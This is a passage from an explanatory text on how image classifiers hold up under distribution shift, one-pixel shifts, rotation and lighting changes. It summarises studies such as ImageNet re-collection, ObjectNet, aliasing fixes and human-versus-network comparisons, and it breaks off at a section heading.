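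Every network did worse on the new pictures, mostly by 11 to 14 points. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, which started the field's rapid progress in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance can't explain such large drops, because with 10,000 pictures it shifts accuracy by at most about one point either way.

An obvious possible cause of the drop was overuse of the old test set. Researchers had compared their networks on the same pictures for almost a decade, which breaks the condition that nobody uses those pictures to choose a classifier. If overuse were the cause, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy, because they followed the longest period of selection. But the ranking barely changed, and each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old set went with 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues point out that overuse could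 still have lowered every network's accuracy by about the same amount.

Recht and colleagues think the more likely cause of the drop in accuracy is that the new pictures were slightly harder. They illustrate this with a simple model in which each picture has a difficulty and each network has a skill. The chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty through the cumulative normal curve, Φ. Making the pictures harder then lowers every network's score but keeps the order. The formula new accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − 0.34) turns 82.9% into 72.9% and 56.5% into 43.0%, each within about a percentage point of the measured result. They don't claim that the model is the true explanation.

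They also showed that small changes in how test pictures are chosen can shift the scores. They recorded the share of workers who had selected each picture as an example of its category, and used these shares to build three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs.

| Average share of workers who selected the picture | Change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|
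| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The main results come from the first of these sets, because the original pictures had an average share of 71%. The match is less exact than these figures suggest, because only about ten workers judged most pictures. That makes the share a noisy estimate, and pictures chosen for a high estimate will tend to have a lower true value. Some of the 11.8 points may therefore come from pictures that were less typical than their scores suggested. The networks would then look better, but the test score would be no more dependable as a forecast, since a careful team trying to reproduce the source still missed it by enough to undo about five years of progress. Recht and colleagues did not test people on the new ImageNet pictures. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, they found that the new pictures hardest for networks were not noticeably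 harder for people.

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes, because photographs that people share online tend to show objects the usual way up and in the usual place. An app randomly assigned each worker a room, a position for the object, which it showed with an animated block, and one of three camera angles. As a result, a frying pan might be on a bed, or a chair might be on its side. Of 95,824 pictures, 50,000 passed the checks. They cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet.

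On the categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than they did on ImageNet's own pictures. ResNet-152, a widely used network, recognised 29% of the objects. Additional training on eight ObjectNet pictures per category raised its accuracy by only 10 points, compared with about 37 points on other datasets, and training on 64 per category brought it to 50%. Seven people who listed the objects they saw in the pictures were right about 95% of the time.

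Barbu and colleagues tried to estimate how much each factor contributed to the drop in accuracy, and reported gaps between the best and worst settings of 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle. These figures are weak evidence because the researchers ranked the settings within each category by the network's accuracy, then averaged the ranks, and sorting by results creates a gap even where there is no effect. Each category has about 160 pictures, or 40 for each of the four rooms used as backgrounds. At these accuracies, chance alone would put the best room more than ten points above the worst. The total drop in accuracy doesn't depend on this analysis.

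Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, raised a different objection, that many of the pictures contain several objects but a classifier can give only one label. Borji drew a box around the right object in each of 18,574 pictures and ran networks on the boxes alone. The networks scored 20 to 30 percentage points higher on the boxes than on the whole pictures. However, Borji's whole-picture scores were lower than the published ones, so the boxes recovered only about 10 to 15 points of the reported loss. Borji also found some wrong labels and some objects that people could hardly recognise, but still concluded that the networks' accuracy dropped sharply on this set.

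### Many rules with the same score

Even when the training data don't conflict with the task, they may not determine which rule a classifier learns. Suppose two pixels always have equal values in the source of the training and test pictures. A linear classifier that gives them weights of 1 and 1 will produce the same scores on those pictures as one that gives them 3 and −1, because both add twice the shared value. No picture from that source can distinguish the two rules. If a shadow later leaves the first pixel at 0.2 and the second at 0.8, the first rule adds 1.0 to the score and the second subtracts 0.2.

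D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many classifiers with about the same test error. They distinguish this from a flaw in the training data that makes the wrong cue useful for predicting the label. In one medical dataset, for example, doctors had marked suspicious moles with surgical ink. Classifiers trained identically on such data should all share the defect, whereas those produced by an underspecified procedure should differ from one another.

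The researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million pictures, but varied only the last stage of training. They then tested all the copies on ObjectNet and on ImageNet pictures with strong artificial damage.

| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (spread) | BiT: mean accuracy (spread) |
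|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Coarse pixels | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread is one standard deviation, in percentage points. For ResNet-50, it is about 24 times as large on coarse pixels as on the standard test. Standard accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy on the damaged pictures, so an engineer could not have picked the better copies in advance. The performance of ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

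Underspecification explains less of the average loss than these comparisons might suggest. The accuracy of all 50 copies of ResNet-50 fell by about 50 points on ObjectNet, and the copies ended within a fraction of a point of one another, so the cause of the fall was common to them all. The seed had more influence on the answers to individual pictures. Two copies gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures. Part of that increase comes from the higher error rate, since two networks that are both wrong can give different wrong answers.

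### How current models do on these tests

Models now score far higher on ObjectNet. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a family of networks trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures. The networks classify a picture by matching it to a category name, without special training on ImageNet's labels. The largest scores 88.2% on the ObjectNet categories shared with ImageNet, slightly above its 85.4% on ImageNet itself.

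| Network | ImageNet | Re-collected ImageNet | ObjectNet, shared categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 29% |
| BiT | 86.2% | not reported | 52.0% |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 83.5% | 77.9% | 84.7% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% |

BiT and the largest Perception Encoder score within a point of each other on ImageNet but 36 points apart on ObjectNet. Their ImageNet scores alone gave no reason to expect this gap. Its size may depend partly on how many labels each network had to choose from, and the Perception Encoder's score drops to 79.0% when the test includes all 313 ObjectNet categories.

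Current models still score about six percentage points lower on the re-collected ImageNet pictures than on the original test pictures. In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several recent networks under a single procedure. The medium Perception Encoder fell from 83.6% to 77.9%, and SigLIP2, another network trained on captioned pictures, fell from 83.8% to 77.8%. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to older networks predicts about 73% for both, so these models lost about half as much accuracy as older networks would have.

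Scores at this level also depend on errors in the test labels. According to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy on ImageNet rises from 76.4% to 82.4% when the labels are corrected. Because label errors can change a score this much, it is hard to attribute a six-point difference between two test sets to vision alone.

*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) tested 25 volunteers, who each sorted 600 ObjectNet pictures into ten categories. They were right 92% of the time when the picture appeared for 200 milliseconds and 86% at 50 milliseconds. The best models, including one trained on captioned pictures, matched the volunteers' accuracy at 200 milliseconds. The experimenters had left out blurred and partly hidden objects and limited the models to the same ten categories, so the result is weak evidence of how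 models and people would compare at naming objects freely in a cluttered room.

Scores still drop sharply on harder visual tasks. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws and paper folding, each with a standard set and a set from a different distribution. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard puzzles and 80.6% on the others, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3% and 48.7%. The models were not trained on either set for the test, so the drop is only indirect evidence about distribution shift. The second set may just be harder.

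### Can enough data make every condition familiar?

The ObjectNet results suggest a reply to the argument so far. If the training data are varied enough, their source already includes every condition the system will meet, so the test-set guarantee applies. A set of 5.4 billion pictures presumably includes plenty of chairs on their sides. ObjectNet may therefore hardly be a new source for a network trained on them, and we would then expect the network's high score under the guarantee.

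This is probably a large part of why the scores rose. As a general claim it needs more support, because conditions combine. Six kinds of nuisance, such as angle, light, blur, distance, background and weather, with ten levels each, make a million combinations for every object. No collection will have them all for 1,000 categories, so the claim depends on networks doing well on combinations they were not trained on. Geirhos and colleagues tested a simple version of this by leaving one type of noise out of training, and their networks failed on it. A convincing test today would remove a condition from a web-scale training set, train a network on the rest and measure its accuracy on the missing condition. It would be hard to make sure that the condition is absent from billions of pictures. Barbu and colleagues put a thin red border round every ObjectNet picture so that others could find stray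 copies in training data, but the border doesn't help anyone find similar photographs taken by other people.

The volunteers in the 2018 experiments had never encountered many of the exact distortions, but they coped with most of them better than the networks did. This is evidence that robustness doesn't require seeing every distortion beforehand. Larger networks may have acquired a similar ability, and their results on artificial distortions have improved a great deal.

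Familiarity with a condition would also have to make the classifier accurate in that condition. In the snow example, the training source included snow, but so rarely that failing on most of the snow pictures raised the test error by less than one point. A test of the reply would therefore need enough pictures of each rare condition to measure accuracy on it separately. It would also need to repeat the training with several seeds, because BiT's copies still differed under low contrast after training on 300 million pictures. None of this would fix worst-case accuracy, because the classifier that fails on one variant in a hundred fails on variants drawn from its own training source.

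The world also changes after the data are collected. Recht and colleagues limited their search to photographs from the same years as those in the original ImageNet, partly because cars and mobile phones had changed so much since then.

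## Shifting the image by one pixel

Engineers tried to handle small shifts through the classifier's design instead of relying on training data alone. The convolutional network, long the standard design for image classifiers, treats every position in a picture alike, so its answer was supposed to stay the same wherever an object appeared. Azulay and Weiss quote Kunihiko Fukushima, whose "neocognitron" inspired the design, as writing that moving a pattern does not affect the final layer's response at all. Yet modern convolutional networks sometimes change their answer when a picture moves by a single pixel, largely because of a step that saves computation.

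### Convolution, pooling and subsampling

A convolution slides a small filter over the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. In one dimension, a filter with the weights −1 and 1 subtracts each value from the next, so it responds at an edge where dark meets bright. The weights are the same everywhere, so when the edge moves by one pixel, the response does too. Many networks average the last layer's responses over all positions before they assign a label, and this average stays the same when the responses only change position.

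Computing every filter at every position in every layer would take a lot of computation. Networks therefore drop positions between layers, often keeping one in two along each axis, which is called subsampling. Maximum pooling does this by dividing the responses into blocks and keeping the largest value in each. Pooling seemed to add tolerance to small shifts, because a feature can move within its block without changing the maximum. But the output can change when a feature crosses from one block into the next.

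| | Input, in pairs | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0,0 / 1,1 / 0,0 / 1,1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Shifted by one place | 0,1 / 1,0 / 0,1 / 1,0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The striped pattern has become uniform, and the sum has doubled from 2 to 4, so averaging over positions no longer hides the shift.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019), the source of this example, splits maximum pooling into two steps. The first replaces each value with the larger of itself and its right-hand neighbour, pairing the last value with the first. This turns the original signal, 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1, into 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1, and shifting the input shifts this list by the same amount. The second step keeps every second value, which gives 0,1,0,1 if the count starts at the first place and 1,1,1,1 if it starts at the second, so the damage comes entirely from this subsampling.

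The sampling theorem explains why. Reconstructing a signal requires sampling it at least twice as often as its fastest component repeats, so keeping every second value is too sparse for anything that repeats faster than every four places. The list 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1 contains such a component, an alternation of −¼, +¼, −¼, +¼ on top of a slower pattern. Keeping every second value turns this alternation into a constant, either −¼ or +¼ depending on where the count starts. The whole list averages ¾, so the samples average ½ or 1. This effect is called aliasing, and it also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards.

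The problem grows with depth, because each further subsampling multiplies the shift needed to realign the image with every layer's sampling grid. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, the combined factor is 60, so they expect exact invariance for only one shift in 60 × 60 = 3,600. When they trained classifiers on the responses of individual layers, one-pixel shifts changed the answer less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones. As expected from this explanation, *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that accuracy peaks when the shift is a multiple of the pooling step and dips in between.

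Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many current systems, have a similar problem in their first step. They cut the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and use weighted sums to turn each patch into a list of numbers. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, point out that this step is a convolution that keeps only one position in 16 along each axis. When the picture moves sideways by one pixel, each patch loses a column on one side and gains one on the other, and every remaining pixel value is multiplied by a different weight. Many transformers also add a code for each patch's position in the grid, so even a shift of exactly 16 pixels changes the numbers.

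### Why training on shifted copies was not enough

A network could still learn from examples to ignore shifts. Engineers usually train on random crops of each picture, so a picture and its one-pixel shift are equally likely to appear in training. In 2018 Azulay and Weiss tested six networks trained this way on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They made one fixed, imperceptible change to each picture, without searching for one that would change the label. When they moved an ordinary crop by one pixel diagonally, the label changed on 5 to 14% of pictures for the five networks in their table. When they shrank the picture to about 100 pixels, placed it in a black frame and moved it by one pixel, the label changed on 11 to 29%. The often-repeated figure of 30% comes from the worst network in this second test, where the pictures were unusually small.

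The gap between the two tests suggests that the networks had learned invariance only for pictures like those in the training set. Those pictures are very alike. Nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet, for instance, are centred close-ups of the face. Azulay and Weiss scored each test picture by its similarity to its ten nearest training pictures. The chance that a one-pixel shift changed the label was close to zero for the most typical pictures and approached 30% for the least typical, even with ordinary crops. Adding more kinds of shifted copies to the training set helped mainly within the range of sizes those copies covered.

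### Wrap-around and realistic shifts

Researchers have often tested shifts by moving the pixels that fall off one edge to the opposite edge. This wrap-around shift is convenient because no information enters or leaves the image, so any change in the output must come from the network. When a camera turns slightly, however, one strip of the scene leaves the view and a new strip enters on the other side.

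Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested realistic shifts by resizing each picture to 256 by 256 pixels, cutting out a 224 by 224 crop, and moving the crop. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the object stays inside every possible crop, so a missing object could not explain a changed answer. The models included OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels.

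They measured stability in the two ways described earlier, under a random shift ("consistency") and under every permitted shift ("adversarial robustness", which unlike worst-case accuracy does not require the output to be right). They applied both measures to the label and to the network's internal representation, the list of 512 to 2,048 numbers from which it computes the label. Since a shift nearly always changes that list a little, they used the list to look up the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and counted a change when the look-up returned a different picture. The table gives the share of pictures on which the output changed.

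| | OpenCLIP, 1 pixel | OpenCLIP, 9 pixels | DINOv2, 1 pixel | DINOv2, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, random shift | 5.6% | 9.5% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Label, at least one shift | 14.6% | 34.8% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| Retrieved picture, random shift | 18.0% | 29.8% | 15.2% | 25.2% |
| Retrieved picture, at least one shift | 43.0% | 77.8% | 37.6% | 73.1% |

The paper's headline figure of about 40% is the share of pictures whose internal representation changes significantly under the worst of the eight possible one-pixel shifts. A random one-pixel shift changes DINOv2's label on only one picture in 42. Much of the steep rise at nine pixels comes from the number of shifts tried, because there are 360 ways to move a crop by up to nine pixels along each axis.

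It is harder to judge how much the retrieval figures matter. When two of the 1,300 candidates are almost equally similar to the test picture, a tiny change in the numbers can swap them, and Shifman and Weiss note that the retrieved pictures resemble the original. They measure the representation because engineers build other systems on it, for searching or for finer distinctions than ImageNet's labels, and a stable label in one task does not guarantee a stable answer in another. Some cases also involve more than a near-tie. DINOv2's confidence that a picture showed a golf ball swung widely as the crop moved sideways by a few pixels. In other examples the confidence rose and fell in a regular pattern, which Shifman and Weiss attribute to the patches.

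### Blurring, and designs without aliasing

The standard way to prevent aliasing is to blur a signal before subsampling it. Engineers had tried average pooling, which blurs, but maximum pooling gave better accuracy. Zhang proposed taking the maximum first, then blurring, then subsampling. In the example, replacing each value of 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1 with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour gives 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, repeated. Taking every second value then gives either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75 four times, depending on where the sampling starts. The two lists still differ, but both add up to 3.

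On ImageNet, the blur raised the share of shifted pairs in which ResNet-50 gave both images the same label from 89.2% to 91.3%. Doubling the network's depth without blurring raised that share by only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, although it discards information. The widest blur added only about 12% to the running time of the one network that Zhang timed.

Blurring also brings only a modest gain. When Azulay and Weiss put small pictures in black frames, one-pixel shifts still changed the labels from networks that used blurring about 15% of the time. They argue that blurring would be enough if a network only computed weighted sums, but the non-linear functions between the sums create new rapidly varying components. They illustrate this with a single spike in two neighbouring positions.

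| | Spike at the fourth place | Spike at the third place |
|---|---|---|
| After blurring | 0,1,4,6,4,1,0 | 1,4,6,4,1,0,0 |
| Every second value | 0,4,4,0 (sum 8) | 1,6,1,0 (sum 8) |
| Values below 5 set to zero | 0,0,0,0 (sum 0) | 0,6,0,0 (sum 6) |

The blur does its work, and the next step undoes it.

Dropping subsampling altogether avoids the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without it on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. The network was fully invariant to shifts and about as accurate as the version with subsampling, at roughly 80%. This approach is impractical for larger pictures. Zhang estimated that the later layers of a typical network would need between 4 and 256 times as much computation.

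A network can get exact invariance with less computation by choosing which values to keep based on the signal itself. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) does this with a method called adaptive polyphase sampling. Of the two candidates 0,1,0,1 and 1,1,1,1, the network keeps the one with the larger norm. A shift swaps the candidates' places, but the network still keeps 1,1,1,1. This works perfectly for wrap-around shifts by whole pixels, but real movement is rarely by whole pixels, and a half-pixel shift produces values that were in neither list.

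Michaeli and Soudry tried to make a transformer handle shifts of a fraction of a pixel. They filtered out rapidly varying components before each subsampling step. They also computed each non-linear function on a finer grid, so they could remove the rapidly varying components it created before returning to the original grid. They made attention, the step that combines information across patches, equivariant to shifts. They compared three versions of the same network under wrap-around shifts.

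| | Accuracy | Same label after a whole-pixel shift | Same label after a half-pixel shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version is 0.2 points less accurate and takes seven times as long to train, mainly because of the repeated resampling. Whether it is worth using depends on how well its stability carries over to realistic shifts. Michaeli and Soudry found it more stable under those shifts than all the other networks they compared, though not perfectly stable. Shifman and Weiss had found the same for an earlier convolutional design of this kind. Under realistic one-pixel shifts, at least one shift changed the retrieved picture for 10% of pictures, compared with 41% for an ordinary network of similar design. Removing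 aliasing thus solves most of the problem, but it can't make a network ignore the new strip of scene that a realistic shift brings into the picture.

*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) reports 100% consistency under shifts with a new subsampling rule, but only on datasets of very small images.

### Choosing the crop by a fixed rule

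Shifman and Weiss change the network's input and leave the network itself unchanged. Their method scores every possible crop of the image with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. If the image shifts but the same part of the scene scores highest again, the classifier receives exactly the same numbers and must give the same answer. The crop does not have to be centred on the object. The scoring formula can even use a random filter, as long as the filter stays the same.

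Counting crops shows how often this works. A 224 by 224 picture contains 85 × 85 crops of 140 by 140 pixels. The picture and its eight one-pixel shifts together contain 87 × 87 crops, and all nine versions share 83 × 83 of them. If the overall winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability that it is among the shared crops is (83/87)², or 91%. In that case, no one-pixel shift can change the output. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the probability falls to (67/103)², or 42%. In practice the output stays the same more often than this, because a good classifier often gives the same answer to two different crops.

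With a scoring filter that favours a bright centre and a darker surround, the share of pictures for which some one-pixel shift changed the picture DINOv2 retrieved fell from 37.6% to 4.9%. The share for which some one-pixel shift changed the label fell from 6.6% to 1.2%. The filter helped less at nine pixels, where the share with a changed label fell from 15.8% to 10.6%.

The method lowers accuracy because each selected crop covers only 39% of the picture's area. DINOv2 dropped from 84.1% to 82.4%, and ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, from 83.5% to 78.9%. Larger crops reduce accuracy less but overlap less reliably. For someone who only needs DINOv2's labels, losing 1.7 points of accuracy across all pictures seems too much to prevent changes that a random one-pixel shift causes 2.4% of the time. The method makes more sense when the internal representation has to stay stable. Under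 wrap-around shifts by whole pixels, which keep every crop intact, a version of the method achieves 100% stability and lowers DINOv2's accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Vision-language models still have this problem. Besides the Qwen and GPT-4o models discussed earlier, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested several others with wrap-around shifts of up to 16 pixels. At least one shift changed the answer on 17% of pictures for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 14% for InternVL and 24% for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The older LLaVA-1.5 did best, at 11%, but it shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, which also shrinks the shift. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on another set of pictures, shifts affected 31% of questions that required counting objects but 14% of those about the scene as a whole.

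Evidence on newer models is more indirect. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) shifted the patch grid by half a patch along one axis, the other, or both, and averaged the predictions from these three positions and the original. This raised the score for labelling every pixel of a photograph from 43.8 to 45.2 out of 100 with DINOv2, and from 48.8 to 49.6 with its successor, DINOv3. On street scenes, the four passes took about four times as long as one. The improvement suggests that some errors depend on where the grid falls, but it is small, so the average score hardly depends on the grid's position.

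*What DINO saw* (2026) likewise found that a wrap-around shift left DINOv2's score on a similar task almost unchanged, at 0.760 against 0.762. The test undid the shift on the grid of patches, which is exact only for shifts by whole patches, so the result is weak evidence about a shift of one pixel. The average can also stay the same while many individual answers change, if about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

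Published shift tests don't seem to cover the newest closed models yet. Jung and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they varied only the exposure, not the position.

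## Changes of angle and lighting

A shifted picture contains nearly the same pixel values as the original in different places, so moving them back undoes the shift. Turning an object or moving a lamp changes the picture in ways that rearranging pixels cannot undo. Each pixel's brightness depends jointly on the surface, its shape, the light and the camera's position, and the picture records only that brightness.

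For a matte surface under one distant lamp, a good approximation is

brightness = reflectance × strength of the light × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the lamp. A patch that reflects 80% of the light and faces 60 degrees away from the lamp has a brightness of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A patch that reflects 40% and faces the lamp directly also has a brightness of 0.4. Dividing by the signal from a white patch, as in the earlier example of colour constancy, doesn't separate the two cases, because the white patch has an angle of its own.

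A crude face can be modeled as three flat patches that each reflect 60% of the light. In face A, the cheeks point 45 degrees to either side. In face B, which is flatter, they point 35 degrees. The lamp stands 45 degrees to the left or right.

| | Left cheek | Forehead | Right cheek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face A, lamp on the left | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Face A, lamp on the right | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
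| Face B, lamp on the left | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

Moving the lamp changes face A's picture by a Euclidean distance of 0.85. Replacing face A with face B changes it by only 0.10.

Turning the head also moves different parts of the face by different amounts. Seen from far away, a point that lies *x* to the side of the neck's axis and *z* in front of it moves to *x* cos φ + *z* sin φ when the head turns by φ. With a turn of 34 degrees, the tip of a nose 12 cm in front of the axis moves 6.7 cm sideways, while an ear 8 cm to the side moves 1.4 cm. The picture gives *x* but not *z*, so pixel positions alone don't determine where each point should go. The turn also hides one ear and exposes skin that was not in the first picture. It changes the angle between each patch and the lamp, so the brightness changes too.

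### When the lamp matters more than the person

Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition*, measured this effect by comparing photographs of 25 men without glasses, beards or moustaches, with the eyes and nose always in the same place in the frontal pictures. They counted a face as missed if two pictures of it, one lit from the left and one from the right, differed more from each other than one of them did from another man's picture under the same light. When they compared raw pixel values, they missed all 25 faces, and each man's picture was closer to every other man's under the same light than to his own under the other light.

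The researchers then tried 107 ways of processing the pictures before comparing them, including edge maps and filters like those in the early stages of human vision. Most still missed more than half of the faces. The best missed five of the 25, and it responded mainly to horizontal features such as eyebrows and mouths. These stand out because of their colour, which the lamp's direction affects less than it affects shading. Results were worse when the head turned 34 degrees. Comparing the unprocessed pictures again missed every face, and every form of processing missed more than half.

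Correcting for one kind of change could also cause errors on another. Raw comparison recognised all the men when they smiled, but comparison using a horizontal filter missed 34% of the smiling faces.

People who had learned several of these faces recognised more than 97% of new pictures taken from a different angle or in different light. Their task may have been easier because they did not have to tell all 25 men apart. But when people learned and saw the faces upside down, they recognised only 85% at new angles and 89% under new light. Simple filtering should work about equally well on upright and upside-down faces, so Adini and colleagues concluded that people also use knowledge specific to faces.

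Some such knowledge is necessary. Adini and colleagues cite a proof by Moses and Ullman that the only functions of a picture that are invariant to lighting for arbitrary objects are useless ones that give every object the same value. Suppose an object consists of patches whose tilt and reflectance can take any value. For any objects A and B, there is then an object C that looks exactly like A under the left lamp and exactly like B under the right one. An invariant function must give A and C the same value because they share a picture, and B and C the same value for the same reason, so A and B also get the same value. The proof doesn't apply to a restricted class such as faces, because object C will usually not be a face.

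### Errors after small turns

Deep networks learn from training pictures that may show an object from only a few angles. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of unfamiliar angles using detailed computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire engine. Inception-v3, a widely used network at the time, recognised 83% of them in typical views. When the objects were placed and turned at random, its median accuracy per object was 3%. For some poses it had recognised, turning the object by 8 to 10 degrees caused an error.

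The 3% accuracy overstates the effect of turning the objects, because the random poses also varied the distance, and most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues didn't measure how people did on these pictures. They also found that bright, medium and dark lighting gave similar scores, but accuracy was already too low to fall much further. They tried to fix the errors by adding pictures of the misclassified poses to the training set, but this did not help much with other objects of the same classes.

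These failures could still have come from poses that were missing from the training data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, ruled this out by generating the training data themselves. They rendered about half a million pictures of objects in 11 categories, all with the same plain material and background. They varied the camera's position, direction and lens angle, and the position, size and colour of up to four lamps, sampling each evenly from a fixed range. The test pictures came from the same ranges.

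The researchers started with pictures that a network had classified correctly and searched nearby camera positions, within the training range, for one that caused an error. They did the same with the lights. For 71% of the pictures, they found a camera position that made ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, fail. The average move was 1.83% of the available range. The camera was between 0.5 and 8 units from the object, so if the available range is the full 16 units across, the average move was about 0.3 units. At a distance of 4 units, a move of that size would change the viewing angle by at most about 4 degrees.

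| Network | Accuracy | Error found by moving the camera | Error found by changing the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet18, trained on other pictures first | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Network with blurring | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Network with adaptive sampling | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 65% |

The networks with blurring and adaptive sampling, the remedies for shifts described in the previous section, failed less often than ResNet18, but it is not clear that shift invariance was the reason. Across all seven networks in the study, the more accurate ones almost always had fewer errors found by moving the camera. Madan and colleagues also report that mistakes were scattered evenly over the camera positions. If a network errs on a quarter of all views and the errors are scattered this way, a search will often find one close by. The experiment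 did not include people, who may also have found some of the views hard.

A simpler experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of low accuracy. The researchers trained small networks to separate two kinds of points, one with every coordinate between −10 and 10 and the other with every coordinate between 20 and 40. The networks' average accuracy on new points was above 99%, but their worst-case accuracy was almost zero. For nearly every correctly classified point, the search found a misclassified one nearby that belonged to the same class and fell within the training distribution. Enough training data fixed this for points with 20 coordinates. Points with 100 coordinates needed almost 100 times as much data, and for points with 500 coordinates, even 10 million training points weren't enough.

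### People and machines on turned objects

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested people and deep networks on the same pictures, which none of the studies above did. They rendered each of 51 objects, such as a canoe, a corkscrew and an acoustic guitar, upright and in 180 random rotations. They then gave the pictures to EfficientNet, which had done best among 37 networks in an earlier test of unusual poses. For each object they kept the upright view, one rotated view that EfficientNet recognised and one that it did not. EfficientNet recognised every rotated view of six objects, so the final set had 147 pictures.

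Each picture came with two names, the right one and a wrong one that EfficientNet had ranked highly. The researchers tested 24 people, five vision networks other than EfficientNet and seven vision-language models. Half of the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed each picture. Everyone then answered the same questions again without a time limit, taking two seconds on average.

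| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| SWAG, the best pure-vision network tested | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

Guessing gives 50%, so a network could score 70% by recognising 40% of the pictures and guessing the rest. SWAG was trained on 3.6 billion photographs. The networks scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were only 10 degrees from upright, so the artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain the drop.

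Ollikka and colleagues point out that using a network to choose the poses may have biased the test against networks. They therefore looked separately at the turned views that EfficientNet had recognised. People identified nearly all of these correctly, and SWAG identified 82%. The five networks averaged 80% on these views and 54% on the views that EfficientNet had failed to recognise.

EfficientNet had misclassified 47% of the turned pictures, but in the earlier test it failed on only about 14.5% of random poses. If the turned pictures had included its failures at that lower rate, the five networks would average about 76%, not 67%. This correction is incomplete because the wrong names also came from EfficientNet and may have been especially likely to mislead other networks. Even with the correction, the gap between the networks and people is more than 20 points.

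In *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024) systematically rotated 176 objects. Fifteen people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. The people were more accurate than the neural networks, but both lost accuracy on side views and lost more on views from above or below. Training data and learning objective explained more of the differences in accuracy between networks than basic design did.

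The reason Gemini did so well is less clear. People and vision-language models could compare both names with the picture, so someone who had first seen a matchstick might look again after reading "stretcher". Pure-vision networks can't do this because they score a fixed list of labels. But this ability alone doesn't explain Gemini's result, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had it too and did worse than SWAG. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have trained on more pictures of turned objects, or even on these objects, since computer models of them were available online. Google has published too little about the training data to settle the question.

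### What the extra time might do

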